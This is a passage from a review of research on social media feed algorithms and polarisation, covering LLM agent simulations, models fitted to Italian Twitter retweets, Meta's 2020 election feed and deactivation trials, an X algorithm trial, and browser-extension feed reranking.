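As a minimum standard, the review proposes that researchers test the mechanism or outcome the simulation is meant to explain, compare it with human data or preregistered experiments, and check that the results hold across repeated runs and, where feasible, different settings. In an earlier version, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg reported that most studies used a single run and that none carried out the necessary sensitivity analysis.

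Their own simulation of six interventions only partly meets this standard. They ran each version five times and repeated the basic platform with two other LLMs, which gave similar patterns. But they compared the results with general patterns known from real platforms, and did not check whether agents chose what to repost and whom to follow as people do. They acknowledge that validation is difficult and call their findings a starting point.

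### Can language models predict experimental effects?

A more direct check is to ask an LLM to predict the result of an experiment on people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this for 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative US samples. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as participants in each condition would, then compared its answers across conditions. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. They were also accurate for unpublished experiments, so data leakage does not explain the result. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

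Predictions can correlate highly with true effects and still be the wrong size. If three remedies have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and an LLM predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times too large. Pisani and colleagues, summarising this research, note that LLMs overestimate effect sizes. LLMs may therefore be useful for choosing which remedies to test first, but not for estimating how much each would achieve. The distinction matters because the real effects of feed changes tend to be small.

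Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether LLMs that give realistic answers also predict the effects of interventions accurately. They used three small LLMs to simulate an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, which compared 11 ways of encouraging concern or action about climate change. The LLMs' average error in predicting individual answers was only 7% larger than that of standard regression models. But their error in predicting the effects of the interventions was about twice that of the regression models, at roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with just over 4.

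Across countries, accuracy in predicting individuals' answers was almost unrelated to accuracy in predicting the intervention's effects, with a correlation of 0.10. When Li and Ji gave the LLMs examples of answers from similar people, individual predictions improved, but the errors in predicted effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A researcher who adjusts the prompt until the agents seem realistic may therefore make the simulation less accurate about the intervention's effects.

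The errors were largest for behaviour. People's belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with whether they completed an environmental task, but in the simulated data the correlation was 0.39. The LLMs seem to have inferred actions too directly from attitudes. A simulated platform might have the same problem if agents repost and follow according to their stated politics more consistently than people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also cites the concern that LLMs lack behavioural diversity. If so, a simulation would underrepresent the unusual users who may account for much of a remedy's effect.

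Supporters of LLM simulations reply that the technology is still developing. Stanford University (2025) reported that Jacy Anthis and other researchers were optimistic because even rough methods had given promising results, and that Anthis thought another year of work could bring substantial improvements. Li and Ji used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far weaker than the best current models, so their results do not refute this argument. But better general ability would not by itself show that an LLM predicts the effects of interventions accurately, so researchers would still have to test its predictions against human experiments.

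Another response is to use LLMs to supplement human participants instead of replacing them. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes methods that combine a human experiment with LLM predictions. The human data correct the predictions' errors, and good predictions make the estimated effect more precise. Researchers can also use the methods to decide how to divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. Correcting a simulation of a whole platform this way would require data on how real users and their networks responded to a change in the feed.

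## Models fitted to platform records

Researchers can also estimate a simulation's rules from a platform's records, instead of assuming them or leaving them to a language model. They write a formula for how posts spread, then find the parameter values that best reproduce what users did. To test a remedy, they change one or more of those values and compare the result with a simulation that uses the original values. This counterfactual simulation estimates what the same users would have done in the same period under a different rule.

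In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, a precursor of the models discussed here, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) modelled 454 bursts of misleading stories on Twitter around the 2020 US election, comprising about 10.5 million posts. In their model, each post exposes its author's followers to the story, this exposure leads to more posts in the next five minutes, and interest fades over time. A simulated nudge that reduced sharing by 10% cut total posts by 26% (89% interval 18.1% to 33.5%), because preventing a post also prevents the posts it would have prompted. Combining this nudge with limited use of slowed sharing, post removal and account bans cut the total by 53%.

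Without any intervention, the model produced 10.8 million posts, close to the real total. But the researchers had kept only the 454 of 544 events that the model could reproduce, so some agreement was inevitable. They could not test the predicted effects of the measures, because Twitter would have had to adopt them first.

The model represents a nudge as a cut in each author's follower count, so hiding a post from 10% of followers is the same intervention as persuading 10% of them not to share it. The model also has no network, so it cannot show whether a remedy brings different groups' audiences closer together. The Exposure-Engagement model, which Pisani and colleagues published in October 2026, is meant to separate what users see from how they respond, and to measure segregation.

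### Two stages and six parameters

The model describes how Italian Twitter users retweeted "leaders" (politicians, parties and news outlets) between 2018 and 2022. The researchers kept only users who retweeted a leader in every month of a calendar year, and leaders who posted regularly. This left 7,393 to 9,432 users and 75 to 90 leaders, depending on the year. The full data contained 2.7 million users, so the results describe a small and very active minority.

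From one month's retweets and the number of posts each leader published in the next month, the model calculates how often each user should retweet each leader in that next month:

expected retweets = posts viewed × leader's share of those views × probability of retweeting a viewed post

The first two factors form the exposure stage. A user views *b* posts, plus *a* more for every retweet they made in the previous month. The model then divides these views among the leaders. A leader gets a larger share if they post more often, and if the user and people with similar retweeting habits have retweeted them more.

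The third factor is the engagement stage. Its probability is the share of the leader's posts that the user retweeted last month, raised to the power *δ*. If the user retweeted 4 of 100 posts, the probability is 4% when *δ* is 1 and 20% when *δ* is 0.5.

| Parameter | What it controls | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Extra views per retweet in the previous month | Active users see more posts |
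| *b* | Views that every user receives | Everyone sees more posts |
| *α* | Influence of similar users on exposure | Exposure depends more on the user's own history and closest matches |
| *β* | Influence of those users' preferences | Exposure concentrates on their favourite leaders |
| *γ* | Influence of posting frequency | Frequent posters become more visible |
| *δ* | Influence of the user's past retweet rate | Retweets become fewer and concentrate on favourite leaders |

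The researchers estimated these values for each of 55 monthly transitions. Generally, *α* was above 1 and *β*, *γ* and *δ* were below 1. A *γ* below 1 means that a leader who posts twice as often gains less than twice the visibility.

### How well the model fits

Pisani and colleagues judged the model on three properties of the debate. Engagement is the average number of retweets per user. Attention diversity is the effective number of leaders a user retweets, as a share of all leaders, so someone who divides their retweets equally between two of 80 leaders scores 0.025. For segregation, an algorithm sorts leaders into groups with similar audiences, and a score called modularity measures how distinct the groups are. This method avoids left-right labels, which don't fit Italy's many parties well, but the groups may reflect region or subject as well as politics.

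Across the 55 months, the simulated and real values correlated at 0.86 for engagement, 0.85 for attention diversity and 0.61 for segregation. The model also reproduced individual retweets better than assuming that each month would repeat the last, in every month except March 2020, when Italy's first Covid lockdown began.

Both checks are fairly easy to pass, because the researchers compared each simulation with the same month they used to set its parameters. A stricter test would fix the parameters and then predict later months. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) reports such a test for a model of Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter. With parameters from the first half of 2024, the model predicted four features of the second half with average errors between 9% and 15%. Even this stricter test covers only forecasts for a platform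 that keeps its existing rules.

The Italian simulations also had consistent errors, showing too little engagement and diversity and too much segregation in almost every month. This is probably because simulated users could not retweet a leader they had not retweeted the month before, so they could lose leaders but never gain them. Pisani and colleagues therefore compare simulations only with each other. Differences in diversity between months were only about 56% as large in the simulations as in reality, so the researchers expect the model to understate effects on diversity.

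The same restriction limits which remedies the model can test. Bridging feeds and feeds that add news from unfamiliar outlets work by introducing people to new sources, but in this model nobody ever retweets a new source.

### Four simulated interventions

Two of the interventions target misinformation by changing users' behaviour. Prebunking teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques before they encounter them, and accuracy prompts ask people to consider whether something is accurate before they share it. The researchers simulated both by lowering the probability that users retweet untrustworthy leaders. The full data contained 583 leaders, of whom 99 were untrustworthy.

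For the chronological feed, the researchers showed each user only leaders that user had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often each leader posted. They designed the fourth intervention themselves, after varying the parameters one at a time. Lowering *α* reduced segregation but also engagement, while lowering *γ* raised engagement, so they halved both.

The table shows the average change when every user receives the intervention. The figure in brackets is the share of simulations in which the measure improved, which would be about 50% for an intervention with no effect.

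| Intervention | Retweets per user per month | Attention diversity | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | −1.6 (0%) | −0.001 (under 0.01%) | −0.001 (46%) |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 (0.7%) | −0.0002 (9.9%) | Negligible (49%) |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 (33%) | +0.012 (100%) | −0.11 (100%) |
| Halving *α* and *γ* | +3.8 (100%) | +0.001 (97%) | −0.01 (76%) |

For scale, users in the filtered data averaged somewhere between 11 and 52 retweets a month. With 80 leaders, the chronological feed's gain in diversity is equivalent to each user spreading their attention over about one more leader. The designed intervention improves all three measures, but it improves diversity and segregation only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed does. The percentages account for chance variation within the model but not for uncertainty about its parameters and formulas, so 100% does not mean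 the result is certain.

Pisani and colleagues conclude that, among these interventions, changing what users see does more for the structure of the debate than changing how they respond. They acknowledge that part of this difference may arise because the chronological feed affected posts from every leader, while the behavioural interventions had small effects on a minority of leaders.

The prebunking figure is also doubtful. Its effect size comes from a YouTube experiment that Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) describe in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. Within 24 hours of seeing a prebunking video as an advert, viewers answered one question about which manipulation technique a headline used. The more effective of the two videos had a Cohen's *h* (a measure of the difference between two proportions) of 0.13, and the average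 for both was 0.09.

The simulation applies the 0.13 to retweeting and assumes that the effect lasts a month. If people retweet 10% of the untrustworthy posts they see, this effect lowers the figure to about 6.4%, whereas the accuracy prompt lowers it only to 9%. Better recognition may not reduce retweeting nearly that much. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, found no meaningful change in retweeting after a prebunking video campaign on Twitter. Only about 7.5% of the users they targeted may have seen the video, so they could easily have missed an effect. But they also cite evidence that the video's effect on recognition fades within 48 hours.

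### Partial coverage

Pisani and colleagues also simulated applying each intervention to random fractions of users, starting at 10%, and the effects grew as more users were included. With 10% of users on the chronological feed, attention diversity rose in every simulation and segregation fell in 86% of them.

The effects on engagement and diversity grow in proportion to the share of users treated because, in the model, a user's retweets depend on the previous month's records and not on what other users do this month. Treating 10% of users therefore produces, on average, a tenth of the full effect. Segregation depends on how all users' retweets overlap, so the effect on it need not grow in proportion. The model leaves out interference between users, which in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model turned a 10% nudge into a 26% reduction.

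The simulations also assume that leaders' posting stays unchanged. This is especially questionable for the chronological feed, which makes visibility fully proportional to posting and so gives leaders more reason to post often. Each simulation covers one month, so it cannot show users gradually changing whom they follow.

### Can retweets reveal what users saw?

Because Pisani and colleagues had no record of views, the split between exposure and engagement depends on the model's formulas. Suppose, as a simplification, that both leaders in an example post equally often and that a user's exposure depends only on their own history. If the user retweeted one leader 16 times last month and the other once, the model predicts that this month they will retweet the first 16^(*β* + *δ*) times as often as the second. The sum of *β* and *δ* can be estimated from the records, but not how much each contributes.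 The values below are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| *β* (exposure) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| *δ* (engagement) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ratio of retweets under the existing ranking | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Ratio under the simulated chronological feed | 3.0 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Gain in the effective number of leaders | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The simulated chronological feed removes the influence of *β* and leaves *δ* unchanged. Both versions fit the existing records equally well, but the predicted gain in diversity is about twice as large in version A as in the other.

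The full data contain further clues, such as changes in how often leaders post and the retweets of similar users, but these help to separate the two stages only if the formulas are right. Search engineers face a similar problem when they try to tell whether people clicked on a result because it was relevant or because it was near the top. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that clicks can separate the two explanations if the same results, or results with similar features, appear in different positions. But if the formula is wrong, the estimates are biased, and in the paper's simulations the bias grew as the ranking became less random.

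*Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) points out that formulas that multiply exposure by interest also assume that, among users and posts with the same known features, whether a user was shown a post is unrelated to whether they would like it. The Exposure-Engagement model gives all of a leader's posts the same chance of a retweet from a given user, but a ranking that predicts engagement will tend to show the posts that this user is most likely to retweet.

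An experiment with records of both views and shares suggests that changing the feed alters both what users view and how readily they share it. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the personalised feed with randomly drawn posts for some users of a TikTok-like platform in India. These users viewed 14% fewer posts overall and 27% fewer toxic ones. Their toxic shares fell by only 20%, rather than the roughly 27% expected if they had remained equally ready to share toxic posts. The average rate of sharing per toxic post viewed rose by 18%.

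The simulation of a chronological feed assumes that people view as many posts as before and that their chance of retweeting a viewed post from a given leader does not change. These assumptions may cause smaller errors for a chronological feed than for a random one, which is a more drastic change. However, engagement also fell in Meta's trial of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram.

### Data that would test the model

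Researchers could check the model's estimates of views and retweet rates against exposure logs for even a sample of the Italian users. To check its predictions for a new feed, they would also need users randomly assigned to different feeds. Twitter randomly exempted 1% of users from ranking, and could have compared their retweets with the model's predictions for a chronological feed. If exempt users were as active as others, the filtered data would include only about 70 to 90 of them in any month. Several years of data might be enough to test the predictions for engagement and diversity, but not the prediction that the whole debate becomes less segregated.

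Researchers would learn more from several groups with different amounts of exposure than from one treated group. In Kalra's experiment, all treated users received roughly the same mix of posts, so the experiment alone could not show how sharing responds to different amounts of toxic content. To estimate this, Kalra had to assume that users' behaviour would otherwise have stayed the same over time.

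None of these records measure attitudes, so they cannot show whether users who retweet a wider range of leaders dislike the other side less. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same users, for example with feeling thermometers, and link their answers to what they saw.

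## Experiments that switch a platform or its algorithm off and on

In the autumn of 2020, Meta changed the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part in research. It logged what they saw, and the research team surveyed them about politics before and after the US presidential election. Seventeen outside academics worked on the studies with Meta's researchers. Until then, outsiders had rarely been able to change a large platform's ranking for real users or check what those users had seen. None of the changes measurably reduced polarisation, and researchers have argued since about how much that result means.

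### Three changes to Facebook's feed

Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds. The changes ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The surveys of political attitudes took place after the election, while the changes were still in force. The analysis of each trial covered about 23,400 Facebook users.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for Facebook users and for about 21,400 Instagram users. In a companion trial, much the same team removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feed. A third trial, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, including non-political posts.

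The table shows what Facebook users saw. The last column gives the 95% interval for the effect on affective polarisation.

| Feed | Posts from like-minded sources | Posts from the other side | Time on Facebook | Affective polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | – | – |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 21% less | About −0.03 to 0.03 |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | About 5% less | −0.005 to 0.030 |
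| Fewer like-minded sources | 36.2% | 27.9% | No significant change | About −0.03 to 0.03 |

The approximate intervals come from Cunningham (2023), an analysis of the three trials. The interval for reshares comes from Eckles (2023), *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*. It applies to the participants before weighting to match Facebook's users. Issue polarisation did not change significantly either.

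The chronological feed changed several things at once, and some of these changes might have offset each other. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that it cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. People also spent less time on the platform and used some of that time for TikTok and YouTube instead. Removing reshares cut political news from about 6.2% of the feed to 2.5%, and participants' news knowledge fell by 0.07 standard deviations.

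The third trial changed the political mix of the feed far more than the other two. On a typical day, 92 of a treated user's 255 views came from like-minded sources, compared with 143 of 267 in the control group. But more of the replacement posts came from politically mixed sources than from the other side. Users also partly counteracted the change by reacting to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller share of the posts from the other side.

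### What the null results exclude

A null result with an interval of ±0.03 SD rules out a large effect on the average participant within about six weeks, the typical time between the start of the changes and the surveys. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the trials rule out an effect larger than about 17 months of that growth.

These trials do not rule out an effect as small as the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues later found with redesigned feeds. Before seeing the results, Eckles predicted that every effect on the survey outcomes would be 0.02 SD or smaller, and that effects of that size would be hard to detect in the trials. The standard errors for these outcomes were 0.01 SD or more, and even at 0.01 a trial would detect a true effect of 0.02 SD only about half the time.

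Cunningham argues that the trials are also weak evidence of how much social media has contributed to polarisation over decades. Each trial changed individual users' feeds for a few weeks, but their friends kept the old feed and the effects of years of earlier use remained. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect is 10 or 20 times what such a trial would measure. Multiplying 0.03 SD by those figures gives 0.3 to 0.6 SD, about a quarter to a half of the 1.1 SD by which affective polarisation has grown in 40 years.

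Cunningham also writes that the results are consistent with social media causing all of that growth, but this would require a multiplier of about 37. Other evidence in the same analysis counts against such a large role. American polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest in the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries with similar internet use have not had a similar rise.

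The paper on the like-minded trial gives more immediate reasons why a large change to the feed might have little effect. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median US user saw, and news 6.7%. People also hear about politics from television, friends and many other sources, especially during a presidential campaign. The researchers tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with strong views or little political knowledge, and found none that was significant after correcting for the number of tests. This makes a large effect on one of those groups less likely, but each subgroup estimate is less precise than the overall one.

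### Paying people to leave

If a platform as a whole is polarising, deactivating an account should have a larger effect than changing its feed. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay away for only the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks.

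The larger payment cut daily use by about 83% relative to the control group. The researchers scaled up their estimates to represent the effect of leaving the platform completely, for people who left because of the money. Leaving Facebook changed affective polarisation by −0.031 SD (95% interval −0.062 to just below zero), and leaving Instagram by −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003). Neither result was significant after correction for the number of outcomes. For issue polarisation, the intervals exclude effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction.

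The two estimates for dislike are similar and could reflect a small real reduction, equal to about a year and a half of the long-run increase in the United States. But even the most favourable end of either interval equals only about three years of that increase.

The average for issue polarisation may hide changes in opposite directions. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarisation among strong Democrats and seemed to reduce it among strong Republicans, though the reduction was not significant. This would happen if leaving moved both groups towards Democratic positions.

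Participants who left Facebook still used other social media. Those whose phone use the researchers tracked moved the equivalent of about 26% of the control group's Facebook time to Instagram, other social apps and news apps. Participants who left Facebook also knew less about recent news (0.098 SD) and took less part in politics, mainly online. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a deactivation trial during the 2022 French presidential election. It also combines several such trials and estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 SD.

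People who think social media is polarising often cite an earlier trial by some of the same researchers. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they paid people to leave Facebook for a month and reported that an index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 SD. Cunningham points out that the largest contribution came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. That is closer to a measure of exposure than of attitudes. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.09).

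Allcott and colleagues report that in the 2018 trial issue polarisation fell by a significant 0.10 SD and affective polarisation by a non-significant 0.06 SD. They suggest that the 2020 results for issues may differ because people were getting more political information from other sources during a presidential election, or because the survey questions covered different issues. The 2018 trial therefore gives some evidence that leaving Facebook brings people's policy positions closer together, but little evidence that it reduces dislike of the other party.

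### A comparison feed that changed during the trial

The three feed trials compared each new feed with Facebook's ordinary ranking, which Meta was altering at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud. The paper on the chronological feed had not reported these changes.

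To estimate the effect of these changes, Bagchi and colleagues used separate Meta records of how often people viewed links to news sites. They classified the sites with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets. From election day on 3 November 2020 until 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sites' share of news views was about 24% lower than before. The results were similar with ratings from another organisation, NewsGuard.

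This is a before-and-after comparison, so other events after the election may have contributed to the drop. A surge in false claims about the result could also have hidden part of the drop. The exact dates and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public.

The criticism applies most directly to exposure to untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues found that the share of such content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A reader might conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. According to Bagchi and colleagues, the review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues instead drew the broad conclusion from the trial that algorithms have little effect on exposure to problematic content.

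The share of untrustworthy content was 41% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, but the emergency changes may explain part of that gap. If they caused the whole 24% drop and applied only from election day, after the first 40 of the trial's 91 days, the gap would have been about 32% without them. If they instead applied throughout the trial, it would have been 22%. The ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content in both cases, but these figures are only a rough guide because the two studies define such content differently.

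Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different if they had compared against another ranking system. That is a fair defence of the trial as a test of a chronological feed against the feed Meta was running, but it does not fully answer the criticism, because readers did not know that the comparison feed had changed partway through. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, wrote an editorial to add a more prominent caveat to the paper's conclusions.

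The consequences for attitudes are less certain. The researchers surveyed people after the election, when the emergency measures had probably made the ordinary feed less inflammatory. A chronological feed might have compared more favourably with Facebook's usual ranking, but Bagchi and colleagues have no data on attitudes to test this. The same doubt applies to the trials of reshares and like-minded sources, which ran on the same dates. It applies much less to the deactivation trial, in which people returned to the platform just after election day. Meta's changes after the election therefore cannot explain why leaving Facebook had so little effect on polarisation.

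### Who controlled the Meta studies

The academics had the final say on the analysis plan, which they registered before they had the data, and on the text of the papers. Meta could not block publication and did not pay the academics for the work. But it funded the studies, and some of the academics had previously received research grants or fees from the company.

Meta stated in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed to observe the collaboration, disagreed in part. Iyer quotes him as saying that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

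There is thus little reason to suspect that Meta altered the findings. The greater concern is which questions the researchers could ask and how much they knew about the system they were testing. If a company can change its ranking algorithm during a trial without telling outsiders, it can affect the result without touching the analysis.

### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

In all three feed trials, researchers removed some or all of Facebook's ranking for people who were already used to it. Researchers need participants who are not using a ranked feed to test what happens when people start using one. X had such users in 2023 because it let people choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed.

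Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this setting to run a trial without X's cooperation. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. They asked which feed each person normally used, then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for an average of seven weeks between July and September 2023. Participants received a small payment for staying on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they did so always or most of the time.

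Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed and 1,206 on the chronological one. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, comparing people who switched to the other feed with those who stayed on their original one. The table gives the effects in SD, with 95% intervals where the paper states them in its text. Positive values for the four attitude measures mean a move towards conservative or pro-Kremlin positions.

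| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes on policy and current events | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02, not significant |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01, not significant |
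| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use of and engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |

Among users who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2% called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The two columns differ in their estimates, not just in statistical significance. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the overall index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. Instead it rose slightly, and the estimate for switching off is the more precise one because it is based on three times as many people.

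The shift occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. If that pattern is real, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties on these issues, which an equal shift by everyone would not have done. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to compare such groups reliably.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, and the reported *p*-values imply confidence intervals about as narrow as those in the Meta trials. Seven weeks of a different feed changed people's opinions on current events but not their feelings about the two parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such feelings are too fixed to change much in so short a time, though they note that trials that rerank hostile posts have changed them.

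### How a past feed can outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. To see what the algorithm promotes, they paid willing participants to run a browser extension that collected the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. At the start of the trial 784 people ran it, and 599 did at the end. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and those from news organisations were 58% less common.

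Some users then followed the accounts they had discovered. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end of the trial, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The increase was concentrated in follows of conservative activists. The trial had no detectable effect on whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

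These new follows also changed what people would see without the algorithm. The researchers examined the chronological feeds of people who had started on that setting and had run the extension. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5) for those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had never switched, a relative difference of 60%. The groups had not differed in this way before the trial.

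An "off" test can miss this. Suppose the algorithm leads Ana and Ben each to follow five activists during their first months on the platform. Years later, researchers assign Ana to a chronological feed and Ben to stay on the algorithm. Both still see posts from the activists they follow, so their opinions remain similar. The researchers find no effect, even though both people might hold different opinions if they had never used the algorithm. The trial correctly measures the effect of removing the algorithm now, but not the effect of the years both people had already spent using it.

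Lum and Lazovich's simulation had shown that the effects of a past ranking can persist through the accounts users follow, and Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this among real users. When people switched the algorithm off, the kinds of accounts they followed did not change significantly.

The trial does not prove that the new follows caused the change in opinion. The algorithm could have changed people's views directly through the posts it showed them, and also led them to follow new accounts. To test whether the follows themselves changed opinions, researchers would have to stop some participants from following anyone new, or hide the accounts they had recently followed. The evidence on follows also comes from a minority of the sample, including 556 people in the group that started on the chronological feed.

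Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting follows also help to explain the null result for Meta's chronological feed. This is plausible, but they may explain less on Facebook, where people mostly saw posts from friends, Pages and groups they had chosen. X's algorithm adds many posts from strangers, so users have more chances to find new accounts to follow.

It also cannot explain the small effects of deactivation in 2020. Someone who leaves Facebook no longer sees posts from the accounts they followed there. If those posts had been keeping affective polarisation high from week to week, it should have fallen noticeably within five weeks. Past use could still matter if its effects on people's attitudes last without further exposure. The like-minded trial gives a little evidence against this, since its effects did not differ by how long people had been on Facebook.

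### Were the two starting groups different?

The asymmetry on X might instead come from differences between the people in the two groups. Gauthier and colleagues randomised which feed people used during the trial, but participants had chosen their original feed. The algorithmic feed was the default, so anyone on the chronological feed had changed the setting.

The groups differed somewhat. Users who started on the chronological feed were slightly older (51.6 against 50.1 years on average) and more often had a college education (63% against 56%). They also used X more often and were more likely to use it for news. People who read more news on X might respond more strongly to a change in the political content of their feed. In that case, switching the algorithm on could affect them even if it had no lasting effect on most other users.

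To test this, the researchers reweighted each group to match the other's characteristics, and the results stayed much the same. They also used people's characteristics to predict who would start on the chronological feed. People whose characteristics resembled those of chronological users did not respond differently to the trial, but people who had actually chosen that feed did.

These checks cover only characteristics that the researchers measured. A desire for control, for instance, might lead someone both to reject the default feed and to react differently when made to use it. Gauthier and colleagues accept that such differences may contribute to the asymmetry. People within each group were still assigned to feeds at random, so the finding that the algorithm moved the opinions of people who had been avoiding it holds regardless of these differences. It remains uncertain whether the algorithm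 once moved everyone else's opinions in the same way.

A trial could settle this by switching the algorithm on for a random half of the people who use the chronological feed, then off again for a random half of those. If their opinions and follows stayed where the algorithm had moved them, the effect would be lasting, and differences between self-selected groups could not explain it. Randomly assigning new users to a feed on the day they join would be more informative, because they have not yet been exposed to the algorithm or followed any accounts. Only a platform could easily do this for large numbers of people.

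Regulators may find that a chronological feed option does more for people who have it from the day they join, or who also review the accounts they follow, than for existing users who only change the setting. The Meta trials and the trial on X did not test the option on either of the first two groups.

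## Experiments that test redesigned feeds

The Meta trials depended on Meta's cooperation, and Gauthier and colleagues could only move people between two feeds that X already offered. Researchers can now test their own ranking rules without asking the platform, either by changing the feed inside the user's browser or by using a network that lets outsiders build feeds. Two browser trials found that dislike of the opposing party fell slightly.

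### How a browser extension changes a feed

When someone opens X on a computer, the browser requests posts from X's servers and receives a batch of about 35, including a few adverts. A browser extension, a small program that the person installs, can catch the batch before the page displays it, send the text to the researchers' server, and give the page a reordered batch instead.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension for X's For You feed. The extension's server picks out political posts with a fast classifier, then sends them to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to check for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes. These include dislike of opposing partisans, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counts as hostile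 if it expresses at least four of them.

The server moves a hostile post down the feed by its position times its score times ten. A post in third place with a score of 5 drops 150 places, though users can still reach it if they scroll far enough. This process delays the feed by about three seconds when it first opens. The control group's posts also pass through the server but come back in their original order, so the delay affects both groups equally.

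The method works only in desktop browsers, but most social media use is on phones. Participants must agree to install software that records what they see, and people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Researchers receive only the posts the platform has already selected. If these include few civil posts from political opponents, reordering cannot supply more. Stray and colleagues partly overcame this in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge by collecting posts from chosen accounts and inserting them into people's feeds.

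### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel trials on X in the summer of 2024 and published the results in *Science* in 2025. One trial moved hostile posts down the feed, and the other added more of them. Each had its own control group. All participants saw their ordinary feed for three days, and the treated groups then saw the changed feed for seven.

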